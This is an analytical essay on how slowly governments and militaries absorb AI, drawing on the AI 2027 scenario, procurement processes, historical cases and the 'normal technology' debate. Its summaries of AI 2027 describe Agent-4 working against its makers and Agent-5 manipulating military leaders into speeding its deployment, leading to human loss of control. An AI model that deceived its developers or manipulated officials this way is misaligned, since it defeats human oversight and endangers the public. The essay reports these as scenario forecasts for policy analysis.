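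The 50 officials are most interested in hacking. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but advisers warn the President that this could destroy what makes the company valuable, so he only adds security requirements to the defence contract. After the theft, he puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. By May he has seen an early Agent-3, and his advisers agree that human-level AI is probably imminent. Most other politicians and officials still underestimate the pace. The British government learns nothing, because OpenBrain had agreed to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment but defined deployment as release outside the company.

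A government can know about a new model without using it. In the scenario, the White House is planning in August 2027 for a world in which AI undermines nuclear deterrence, but the armed forces have tried only older models, for data analysis and surveillance. Nobody has yet put the latest models into command and control. The President may know what those models can do while the intelligence unit is still working with something like Agent-1.

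The public finds out in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo suggesting that Agent-4 is working against its makers. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House amends the defence contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. The committee's ten members then vote 6–4 on whether to keep using Agent-4, the world's most capable AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave Congress and the courts out of this decision because they consider both too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed.

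### A Manhattan Project for AI

In June 2024, ten months before *AI 2027*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. He extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms and expected AI to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. He predicted that AI would then make a decade of progress in roughly a year, and that superintelligence would arrive between 2028 and 2030. He wanted the United States to build it first, because he thought it would be the most powerful weapon ever built.

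Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of AGI development. The prediction-market question *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* quotes his forecast that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and that a government project would be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. He expected a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure location. At one point, traders put the chance of such a project at 35%.

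Aschenbrenner's readers disagree about whether to call his plan nationalisation. Buteau writes in *Situational Awareness is the AI acceleration thesis in one place* that Aschenbrenner doesn't necessarily mean literal nationalisation. *AGI as National Security*, a set of notes on the essay, says the companies would "voluntarily" merge into the national effort and work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed do. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls the plan the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. But if Boeing is the model, the merger may not speed up adoption much, since the acquisition system already deals with companies like Boeing. Officials inside the project would have immediate access to its models, but an intelligence unit outside it would still need approvals, tests and training, and perhaps more of them if the government classified the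 models.

A government might also decide that it doesn't need to own the technology. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* makes this case using the example of electricity, which every modern army depends on and which private companies developed without a Manhattan Project. The same is true of steel and computing. Governments were customers for these technologies, and often not the largest ones. The comparison is stronger if AI's military value builds up over decades than if a lead of a few months could disarm an opponent, as officials in *AI 2027* come to fear.

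*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year of work on how to set up and secure a national project, warns that even a willing government would find a takeover difficult. It also says Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated the leading American laboratories. If so, moving their staff to a secure site could bring spies into it.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more concerned with how much time institutions have to decide. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they consider what happens if decades of technological change arrive within a few years. If 30 years of change arrived in three, a legislature that takes two years to pass a law would face 20 years' worth of change between the first draft and the vote. The best AI model in every ministry would help with the drafting, but legislators would still have to agree. Kokotajlo and colleagues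 refer readers to MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of "grand challenges", which covers much more than losing control of AI.

### Bypassed, merged or rushed

The scenarios make three different assumptions about governments. AI research may outpace a government while most of it doesn't know what is happening or can't act. The government may merge with the leading company. Or it may adopt AI in a hurry and skip its usual checks. *AI 2027* includes all three, at different times and in different endings.

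The claim that nobody outside OpenBrain can correct its mistakes assumes that OpenBrain can bypass the government, which requires secrecy as well as speed. The think tank IFP wants Congress to require more openness about automated AI research and to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. The center would also advise senior officials directly. More than five people at the center would then know about a model like Agent-2, though the government would still need the authority to act on what they told it.

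The number of leading companies also matters. *AI 2027* has one clear leader, three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In a follow-up story, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, three American companies compete. The White House places military and intelligence staff in the security teams of all three, and the companies comply. Officials have more sources of information than in *AI 2027*, but no company will slow down for fear of losing to the others, and none has a large enough lead to take time for safety checks.

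The more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* depends on a merger. The committee votes to slow down, and OpenBrain replaces Agent-4, which had reached a multiplier of 70, with a more transparent model that has a multiplier of only 20. The company loses its lead over China as a result. The President restores it using the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry for national defence. He effectively shuts down the five next-best American projects and sells most of their chips to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that this works because the other companies' leaders don't sue, accept token payments and get places in the new organisation. If one of them won a six-month delay in court, OpenBrain would have slowed down without getting the chips it needs to recover.

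In the darker ending, the committee votes the other way, and humans lose control largely because the state adopts AI too quickly. OpenBrain begins using Agent-5 internally in November 2027. By December, about a month later, cabinet members and military leaders can talk to it, with separate copies on extra-secure machines for classified material. In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the armed forces that China is building terrifying new weapons, and they speed up its deployment. If the army still took 18 months to approve and integrate a model, Agent-5 would have much less to control. In this ending, slow procurement would have protected the state in 2028, even though it leaves a state behind in 2026, provided that its rival was slow too.

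For the story to reach this ending, L has to fall from many months to about one. Kokotajlo and colleagues give two reasons for the fall. Fear of China makes delay look dangerous, and Agent-5 is so useful and persuasive that officials come to depend on it. Fear could speed up adoption of much weaker AI, but the second reason requires a system far beyond human ability. Even then, new medicines still go through the American drug regulator, faster than ever before but "excruciatingly" slowly by the standards of superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues evidently expect some institutions to keep their procedures, and in their scenario the military abandons its own mainly because it believes it is in an arms race.

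Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a merger between the government and AI labs, but not on rapid adoption across government, since a national project could have the best AI while ordinary agencies adopted it slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument requires neither, only that collective decisions take longer than the events they are about. That could be true even of a government with excellent access to AI.

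### How the forecasts have fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, early 2026) estimated that progress on the measures it could quantify was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The graders preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 individual predictions concern computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

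The results are mixed. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%. Coding time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the story's original published curve, which contained an error. AI's contribution to AI research was also behind the forecast, mainly because the graders had lowered their estimate of its early-2025 level. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a prediction of $18 billion. One of the graders later said in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further ahead.

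Participants in a separate forecasting survey for 2025 made similar errors, overestimating the SWE-bench score and underestimating AI companies' revenue by about half. Paying customers evidently adopted AI faster than forecasters expected, even though the score improved more slowly. This is some evidence against assuming that use always trails far behind capability. But the revenue totals don't separate government customers from the rest, so they can't show whether agencies kept up.

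If progress continued at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the year of change that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in chips and staff, the graders estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030. With two years between a superhuman coder and superintelligence, an agency with an 18-month delay could use the coder routinely for the last six months, if the company released it. In the original scenario, the same agency would never have got past the access stage.

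Forecasts have since moved closer to the original date again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median estimate for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two ways of estimating how far away the automated coder is, one based on how much AI already speeds up work and the other on revenue. On 10 November, AI Futures Project published a further update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

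The group doesn't want this to happen. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 so that the world would be ready for it, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The delay would close the gap by lengthening D, without requiring governments to adopt AI any faster.

None of these updates tests what the story assumes about governments. The 2025 grading covers benchmarks, time horizons, revenue, company valuations, computing power and the speed of research. In the one graded passage that mentions the government, OpenBrain reassures officials that its model will refuse malicious requests, and the graders discuss only the model's hacking and biological abilities. One reason for this gap is that the government hardly appears in the story before late 2026. Another is that the authors could extrapolate computing power and test scores, but had to rely on expert feedback and about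 25 tabletop exercises for the decisions of presidents and generals.

The prediction about defence contracts is now due to be checked, but "integration is slow" is hard to grade without a number. A better test would record the number of months between three events: a company's first internal use of a model, the first official briefing on it, and its routine use by a military unit. The briefing prediction is the easiest to make precise, with a delay of about a month for Agent-2 and about 50 officials who know what it can do. Congress may already be better informed than it is in the story, where it issues subpoenas only after the leak in October 2027. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, more than a year before the date of that leak.

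## Why do militaries and governments take years to absorb a technology?

The slow integration in *AI 2027* is plausible because a contract is only one step between a military need and routine use. Officials also have to write a requirement, find the money, authorise the software for their networks and test it with its users. Then they have to train people and change doctrine. The law requires some of this time, but much of it comes from the department's own policies or habit.

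### One tool, step by step

Suppose the intelligence unit is American and wants a model that translates intercepts and drafts assessments. Officials first write a requirement, which states what the users need, so that the department doesn't pay for something the users can't use. How long this takes depends mainly on how many offices have to agree, and policy largely determines that number. For software, the department's rules already allow a short document and an agreement with the users. Fixing the requirement too early can do more harm than writing it slowly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, says in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that programmes that build to requirements set years in advance risk delivering costly systems that are already obsolete. If the unit's requirement lists only what this year's models can do, it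 may be out of date before the unit receives funding.

Congress controls spending through the annual budget, so when the unit gets its money depends on a schedule set by law. The President's request is due in early February, for a financial year that starts on 1 October. If the unit's need arises in March 2026, it has just missed one request and must wait for the next, in February 2027. The money then arrives in October 2027 at the earliest, 19 months after the unit asked. The unit can avoid the wait if its command already has money it may spend on software.

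Habits in how weapon programmes are funded make the budget step worse. According to Legis1's summary of GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026), programmes have to secure long-term funding before military leaders fully understand what they need. Managers then have a reason to sign large contracts quickly, because the money may otherwise go to another programme.

The contract sets the price, the service and what the company may do with the government's data. Federal acquisition rules require much of the paperwork, but officials can take quicker routes if they are willing to. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, the defence analyst Branko Ruzic (2026) says it takes 18 months to field prototypes through the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. He gives 18 to 24 months for Replicator, a programme to field autonomous systems in large numbers. Both figures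 run from concept to use, so contracting on these routes must take well under 18 months.

The unit then needs an Authorization to Operate, the government's formal approval of a system's security. FedTech (2025) cites a working group's estimate that a first authorisation takes six months to three years, and that the delay can add more than $1.5 million to a system's operating costs. If capability doubles every four months, the frontier will be 2.8 times as capable as the unit's system after a six-month wait, and 512 times as capable after three years.

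The law requires security authorisation, but the length of the process has other causes. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) traces the requirement to the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which makes agencies run security programmes based on standards from NIST, the national standards institute. Each authorisation covers a particular combination of people, procedures and technology for one mission, so a unit needs its own approval even if a neighbouring unit already uses the same model for a different mission. Much of the delay comes before the formal review, because programme managers may not know which official can approve their system or what that official will demand. Few assessors understand new commercial software, the threats to it, the mission and the rules all at once, so they tend to work through checklists.

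Carroll searched public and internal government sources for data on how long authorisations take and found no benchmarks for the whole process or its stages. Published estimates also use different start and end points. The range of six months to three years is therefore an estimate by people who work with the process, and the median is unknown. Hunt (2025), in *The Pentagon's software approval process is broken. Here's how to fix it*, also describes waits of months or even years, but accepts that the principles behind the process are sound. Security checks matter because an insecure model on a classified network would give an attacker access to the intercepts held there.

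Operational testing shows whether the tool works for its real users under realistic conditions. Department policy requires cybersecurity tests for every programme, and guidance divides them into six phases. In the last phase, testers simulate attacks on a unit that has already received the system and trained on it, so testing can't finish before training has begun. Programmes on tight schedules tend to postpone tests. GAO found that only four of 19 programmes on the department's rapid route had completed, or planned to complete, the recommended cybersecurity assessments before moving to another route.

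How long a test takes also depends on what the tool does. A live trial of the unit's warnings would be slow, because it takes months to find out whether a warning was right. Testing on past cases is quicker, but their outcomes may be in the model's training data.

Analysts might learn to use a new tool in a one-day course, but learning when to trust it takes longer because they have to see it succeed and fail on their own material. Commanders decide how much time to allow, and training takes analysts away from their work on intercepted communications. The last step is to update doctrine, which lets units that have never met work together because each knows what the others will do. Officials can rewrite a doctrine manual in months, but commanders may take years to change how they fight.

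The whole process has no typical length. If the unit already has the money and authorisation takes six months, it could have the model on its network in under a year. If it misses the budget request and starts a three-year authorisation only when the money arrives, it waits 55 months. The nine-month access delay in the earlier example is therefore towards the fast end of this range.

### Ships, aircraft and subscriptions

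The best official figures on delay come from much larger purchases, the major defence acquisition programmes, which the department expects to cost more than $1 billion to develop or $4.5 billion to buy. GAO counted 75 of them in its 2026 assessment. In 43, at least some units already have the system and can operate and maintain it, and reaching that point took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 are expected to take an average of 149 months. The remaining 15 have no date or a classified one. GAO expects the average to rise because several programmes have yet to set new dates after long delays.

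At a doubling time of four months, a model would fall behind by a factor of more than eight billion over 132 months, which is 33 doublings. The formula is meaningless over such a long period, but militaries and governments clearly should not buy AI the way they buy submarines.

The department has a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, for systems that it can prototype or field within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes on this route started with technology that wasn't ready. Many of them spent the time maturing it and had nothing to field. The F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. A commercial AI model has the same advantage, because it already works when a unit asks for it.

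Software has other advantages. A company can give ten analysts a simple version of a program and improve it every few weeks, whereas a ship is no use until most of it is built. Extra copies of the program need no factory. With a subscription, the supplier has already paid for development and the department can stop paying if the tool disappoints, so officials have less reason to demand certainty in advance.

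But software can also take many years to develop. The Next Generation Operational Control System, which was meant to control GPS satellites from the ground, spent more than 13 years in development and cost over $7 billion. In late 2025 the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. GAO had already found in 2019 that the programme wasn't acting on feedback from users and that its list of unsolved problems was growing.

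In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense told the department to prefer a special acquisition route for software, with shorter requirements and frequent releases. A year later, GAO found three programmes using it, up from none, while 48 others used modern software methods on other routes. The programmes GAO reviewed were for the most expensive weapons, where software is often part of a larger machine. Smaller purchases may have followed the order more closely. Still, an order from the top evidently doesn't change much in a year when programmes have already planned around something else.

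### Adoption capacity and the aircraft carrier

Some technologies spread slowly even when every major power can get them. The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains this with his theory of adoption capacity, which he applied to AI in 2018. In this theory, an innovation spreads more slowly the more money and organisational change it requires. The money required depends partly on the cost of each unit and whether civilian customers share the cost of development. The organisational change depends partly on how much the innovation disrupts the military's critical task, meaning what its members see as its purpose, and the status of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

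Railways were easy to finance because merchants wanted them for shipping goods. Access to railways, rifles and the telegraph spread quickly, and every European country had it by the middle of the nineteenth century. Learning to use them well took longer, and Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them in war.

Aircraft carriers show how organisational obstacles slow adoption. Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier but was so committed to the battleship that it saw aircraft mainly as spotters for the battleships' guns. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships, which Horowitz argues helped them see that carriers could strike on their own. Operating carriers well was hard even after everyone understood their purpose. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and China was only starting to become competent in 2018, after two decades of work.

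*Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) gives a more detailed account of the American case, in which the US Navy looks less farsighted. In a 1929 exercise, the carrier *Saratoga* launched a surprise strike on the Panama Canal, and in 1932 the *Lexington* made a mock air attack on Pearl Harbor. Official reports on both exercises focused on what had gone wrong, and in 1939 Admiral Ernest King was still warning against using carriers for sustained strikes. By December 1941 the Navy had seven carriers but still expected battleships to decide a war.

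The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor then crippled the Pacific Fleet's battleships, and carriers became its main offensive weapon by default. In late 1942, carriers still fought alone or in loose pairs, with improvised communications and no common defensive doctrine, and the navy lost the *Wasp* and the *Hornet*. Admirals wrote memos on what had failed, King's staff circulated analyses in March 1943, and new fleet doctrine followed that summer. By early 1944, 15 years after the Panama exercise and after two years of war, Task Force 58 could use many carriers together under standard procedures.

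Horowitz's theory explains why the Royal Navy fell behind in carrier warfare, but not when the US Navy acted on what its own exercises had shown about carriers. That timing depended on the attack on Pearl Harbor, which put many of its battleships out of action. Early adoption also didn't guarantee a lasting lead. Japan began the war with better carrier aircraft and more experienced pilots, but it trained too few pilots to replace those it lost, and its doctrine stayed rigid.

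Horowitz built the theory for major military innovations and says it needs adapting for AI, but it is still useful for the intelligence unit. The financial barrier is low because a subscription is cheap and civilian customers pay for most of the development. The organisational barrier depends on what the unit does with the model. If the model only translates, analysts' jobs change little. If it drafts the assessments, it takes over what senior analysts regard as their real work, and their resistance may have little to do with the quality of the drafts. A unit that uses the model only for translation might therefore absorb it years before one that uses it for drafting, even if both bought the same subscription on the same day.

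### Electric motors in old factories

An organisation can willingly adopt a technology and still gain little from it for years. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and London and New York had generating stations by 1881. Yet according to David (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

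A steam-powered factory had one large engine. According to History News Network, it drove a whole production line through belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked the factory's floors around it. Machines had to stand within reach of the belts, even if workers then had to carry half-finished goods up and down the building. At first, most owners who bought electric power replaced only the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some energy, but the work still moved around the factory as before.

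The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and run only the ones they needed. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that the energy savings mattered less than the greater output industry got from the same capital and labour. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, link the sharp rise in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this new kind of factory. David, quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, says adoption was slow largely because replacing a factory was unprofitable while it was still serviceable.

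The intelligence unit could easily repeat the factory owners' first step. Suppose an analyst takes two days to draft an assessment, and three supervisors then take eight days to review it. If a model drafts it in an hour and the reviews stay the same, the commander gets it after about eight days instead of ten. To gain more, the unit would have to change the review itself. It might let one supervisor check the sources while the model is still drafting, or send out urgent warnings with a note on how confident the analyst is. These changes don't require rebuilding anything, so they could go much faster than electrification did. But a manufacturer who kept the old layout too long could lose customers to a rival with a new factory, while an intelligence unit in peacetime has no such rival and may never find out how much better it could have done. Jeffrey Ding has extended the argument to national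 power, which he thinks depends more on how widely a technology spreads than on who invents it.

### Ukraine's short cut

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine has had far shorter delays. Ruzic reports that initiatives such as United24 and Come Back Alive raise money from civilians for a specific battlefield need within days. Brave1, a pipeline for technology with both civilian and military uses, gets drones, computer-vision systems and electronic-warfare equipment into combat within weeks. Developers work close to the units and update software under fire. Within months of first being deployed by Ukrainian forces, Bumblebee drones, which can carry out the final part of an attack autonomously, had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025.

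Ukraine has merged or dropped most of the early steps in the American path. A soldier tells an engineer what is wrong, which replaces the formal requirement, and donations replace some appropriations. Combat serves as the operational test, and the engineer who built the tool can help the people who use it. People may die when a test fails in combat, but Ukraine accepts this risk because people also die during delays.

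Horowitz's theory explains much of this. Small drones are cheap and rely on commercial technology. Volunteers, small firms and individual units brought them to the front, so established procurement offices could do little to slow them down. But adoption capacity can evidently also rise quickly under threat, as it did in the US Navy after 1941. Outside help also mattered. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt funded the Bumblebee drones, and Carroll credits American companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir and SpaceX with helping Ukraine integrate technology fast enough to keep fighting.

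The figures of days and weeks measure how long a tool takes to reach combat. They don't include the time until a whole army uses it well, so they are closer to an access delay than to L. Ruzic also doesn't report how many products went through the same channels and failed.

Ruzic himself says the system as a whole won't work in peacetime, because only an existential threat makes people tolerate the loose rules and the personal danger. He thinks other armed forces can copy parts of it, such as placing engineers with units and tying contracts to performance in combat. His main proposal is for the United States to test its systems in Ukraine and, later, with other allies at war. This would shorten testing for drones, but only while another country is at war. It would do little to shorten testing for a tool that drafts assessments of a country at peace.

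### How good is the evidence in Ruzic's comparison?

Ruzic treats Ukraine as a special case and compares three systems that are more permanent. He argues that shortages forced Russia to make choices that proved better in combat than those of richer Western armed forces, and that China is now making such choices without the shortages.

| System | What it favours | Speed claimed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
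| Western | Oversight, low risk and technical quality | 5 to 10 years from concept to deployment | Procurement documents and industry reporting |
| Russian | Fast fielding and low cost | Changes to a weapon within weeks | One attack drone, the Lancet |
| Chinese | Both technical quality and speed | No separate figure | Doctrine, official papers and military exercises |

The Western row has the best support. GAO's average of 11 years for the largest programmes is even longer than Ruzic's range. But he compares the time to develop a new Western system with the time to modify an existing Russian one. Comparing software updates on both sides would be fairer and would remove part of the gap, since he mentions that German contractors already send updates straight to the front in response to combat feedback.

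The Lancet's 77.7% hit rate is a Russian claim, as Ruzic acknowledges, but his point about cost doesn't depend on it. At $30,000 per Lancet, each hit costs about $39,000 at that rate, or $90,000 if only a third of them hit. He compares the Lancet with an American Reaper drone that costs $30 million and destroys a hypothetical 100 targets, at $300,000 each. If the Reaper destroyed 1,000 targets, each would cost $30,000, matching his figure for a Lancet that never misses. His comparison also omits the value of the Reaper's surveillance, which he considers its great strength, and the cost of the reconnaissance drones that find targets for the Lancet. One successful weapon can't show how well Russian procurement works in general.

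The case for China is the weakest of the three. Ruzic says he infers it from outside indicators because Chinese institutions are opaque. Articles in the army's newspaper about exploiting slow Western decisions show what some Chinese officers want to do. Exercises show that certain equipment works, but not how long the armed forces took to buy it and learn to use it. China's two decades of work on aircraft carriers also suggest that state direction doesn't make organisational learning fast. Ruzic's evidence does support the narrower conclusion that a weapon improves faster when its makers hear directly from its users and are free to act on what they hear.

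### Which delays can a government remove?

Each step contains several kinds of delay, and they need different remedies.

| Step | An order can remove | Money and staff can shorten | Depends on learning and trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Unnecessary approvals and details fixed too early | Time spent finding out what users need | Knowing what the tool is good for |
| Budget | Limits on moving money, if Congress agrees | Preparing the request | Congress's trust in flexible spending |
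| Contract | Reviews that no law requires | Queues for contracting officers | Judging an unfamiliar supplier |
| Authorisation | Repeat approvals and secrecy about who can approve | Queues for assessors | Relying on another office's judgement |
| Testing | Duplicate tests | Shortages of testers and test data | Waiting to see whether the tool was right |
| Training | Rules that keep staff away from the tool | Shortages of instructors and of cover for absent staff | Experience of the tool's mistakes |
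| Doctrine | Delays in publishing a new manual | Too few exercises | New habits and changes in status |

Orders are most effective at reducing delays in authorising software. Carroll proposes that agencies publish which offices can approve software and which security controls they require, a change she rates as easy. She also wants one military office's approval to count in all the others, except for especially sensitive systems such as nuclear command. In 2026 the Pentagon began to treat such barriers as operational risks. Its rules already let officials reuse approvals, but this has fallen short in practice. An official who accepts someone else's assessment may still be held responsible for a breach, so an order would have to change who is held responsible as well as the paperwork.

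Money and staff matter most where work is waiting in a queue. Most programmes GAO surveyed reported problems with their acquisition workforce, and most weren't replacing staff who had left. If a minister orders faster approvals while the offices that grant them shrink, the assessors will either fall behind or check less. Better tools could help. Carroll suggests using AI to fill in forms and to attack systems continuously to find weaknesses. People would still have to supervise it, and she warns that they may come to trust its results too readily.

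Learning to use a technology is the hardest part of adoption to shorten. The US Navy had carriers, trained pilots and a desperate need, but it took two years of war to turn the ships and pilots into a working system. Even if orders and money eliminated the intelligence unit's access delay, its analysts would still need nine months to learn to use a new model well, and if the doubling time halved, the whole gain from faster access would be lost.

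## Would far more capable AI overcome those delays?

An analyst who needs nine months to learn to use today's model might need much less time with one that could teach her. A sufficiently capable model might also write the documents for its own security approval and find its own flaws before the testers did. L would then fall along with D, and a government could keep up without much reform. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this because they think most of the delay comes from people and rules that better software wouldn't change. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks AI is already spreading by bypassing them.

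### Four stages, four speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users find uses for the products, such as making simple apps for themselves. Finally, organisations, laws and habits adapt.

Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Invention slows down when researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Chu and Evans, cited in the original essay, studied more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. A million automated researchers trained on the same papers might make this worse.

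Turning a method into a dependable product takes longer when mistakes can have serious consequences. The chess program AlphaZero became better than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Second Thoughts' 2025 analysis, *Lab vs. Life*, contrasts it with Waymo's driverless cars, which still couldn't use motorways or drive in snow after 20 years of development. Waymo had to test each version on real roads. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons such testing is slow: developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects.

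Early users then need time to learn what a product is good for. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, users' habits change at a fairly predictable rate, but adaptation is harder to predict because it often requires many people to agree. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the costs of not modernising it are enormous and well known. Better technology has existed for decades, so even better technology wouldn't remove the need for agreement.

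Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. AI changes the world when people deploy it, and deployment depends on data from real use, permission and collective decisions. Self-improvement changes an AI system's design, which includes none of these. In the guide, they write that "external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI systems cannot be overcome" by improving the systems' technical design. This is why their original essay barely discusses self-improvement, which surprised Alexander, who thinks almost everything depends on whether it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slow effects even if it did, and in 2025 they also thought AI researchers were nowhere near achieving it.

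A footnote in the guide weakens the claim that better software can't affect these obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI [recursive self-improvement] is achieved". Achieving RSI would make them more likely to be wrong only if very capable AI had some chance of removing the obstacles.

Their argument assumes that limits outside an AI system are also beyond its influence, which is doubtful. A procurement rule is outside the model, but an official could use the model to identify the rules that cause the most delay, draft replacements and prepare answers to every objection. Someone with authority would still have to adopt the replacements. The guide adds that many limits on AI *should* lie outside it, so the thesis is partly a recommendation. Second Thoughts reads the thesis as a prediction that AI won't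 quickly become general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice to keep human oversight and other safeguards even when dropping them is tempting. A government that fears a rival might drop those safeguards.

### AI as a new colleague

In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander compares two kinds of hospital software. To get a tool that predicts sepsis, the medical director holds long meetings, pays millions of dollars, hires experts to connect the tool to the hospital's systems and sends doctors to training. A doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT just types in the treatment plan. The chatbot needs little preparation because it is general-purpose and somewhat like a person, so a doctor can consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

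A much more capable system could do the whole job of a remote employee, and agencies already know how to give an employee an account, a manager and a task. Employers had to reshape jobs to suit earlier technologies, but AI might adapt itself to the job. Second Thoughts expects this counterargument from people who think AI will arrive quickly.

The two sides disagree about how widely doctors have adopted AI. Alexander cites a study from about 2024 in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The questions or the doctors surveyed must have differed. Narayanan and Kapoor add that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Alexander answers that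 using a tool for a few minutes can matter a great deal. His example is the suspicion that an official used a chatbot to work out American tariffs in 2025, which the government denied.

Most of this use spread because individuals went around their institutions, often against company policy. The intelligence unit's analysts can't do that with intercepts, because their network isn't connected to the chatbot. According to the guide, technologies used to reach people gradually, which gave them some time to get used to a technology before they had to decide whether to use it. New AI features now reach the public at once but still reach classified networks slowly, so Alexander's evidence applies better to political staff with unclassified work than to the unit.

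A human employee also could not start reading intercepts on the first day, because the government would have to vet her first. An agency could vet one AI model and run thousands of copies, but any fault that the vetting missed would be in every copy.

An AI that fits into the existing organisation may also bring less benefit. A remote AI analyst might need no reorganisation, but three supervisors would still take eight days to review each draft. Factories similarly gained little from electricity while they kept their old layout.

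Alexander argues more persuasively that learning from the real world need not be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so 20 years can't be a natural limit. He expects AI to need less data as it improves. An AI that learned as efficiently as a good recruit might pick up the unit's unwritten habits within months. That would shorten the integration delay, though the analysts would still need to learn when to trust it.

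AI companies still send people to do much of this work. The guide mentions OpenAI's "forward deployed engineers", who have worked with the tractor maker John Deere and directly with farmers on pesticide recommendations. OpenAI wouldn't need to send them if a model could fit itself into a customer's business unaided. Tracking how many engineers each new customer needs would help show whether AI is starting to speed up its own adoption.

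Competition could also shorten delays by replacing slow organisations with new ones. Second Thoughts suggests that this competition could come from start-ups, countries with little regulation, and companies that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws. Law firms or software companies could plausibly be replaced this way, but a country has only one army, and no start-up can take over an intelligence service's legal powers. New organisations can enter as contractors or as new units inside the armed forces, but a contractor's model would still need approval before it handled intercepted communications. Governments compete instead with foreign states and attackers, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that an attacker can skip organisational adoption.

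Alexander's most ambitious claim is that an AI company with superintelligence could use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) ridicule forecasters who treat AGI as the alchemists' universal solvent, which will dissolve everything inefficient in human institutions. Their ridicule doesn't show that Alexander is wrong, but his reply doesn't explain how the influence would work. The account in *AI 2027* depends on officials coming to rely on a system far more persuasive than any person.

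The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis but accepts most of their view of institutions, granting that they "might be completely right about diffusion". It objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than about AI, which could still change human life more than any earlier technology. It also argues that AI should be compared with search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off in years rather than decades. These comparisons work well for consumers, but slow institutions remain the problem for a government trying to keep up, whether or not AI is a normal technology.

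### One security approval

A security authorisation shows how much of a delay AI could remove. Suppose the unit's approval for a new model takes 12 months. The figures in the table are hypothetical.

| Step | Months now | Months with very capable AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out who can approve the system and what they require | 1 | 0.5 | Getting answers from busy people |
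| Write the security documents | 3 | 0.25 | Checking them against what the unit really does |
| Find and repair flaws | 2 | 0.5 | Installing and retesting the repairs |
| Wait for an assessor | 2 | 2 | The queue |
| Assess the system | 2 | 0.75 | Checking the AI's findings |
| Decide whether to accept the remaining risk | 2 | 2 | The official's judgement |
| Total | 12 | 6 | |

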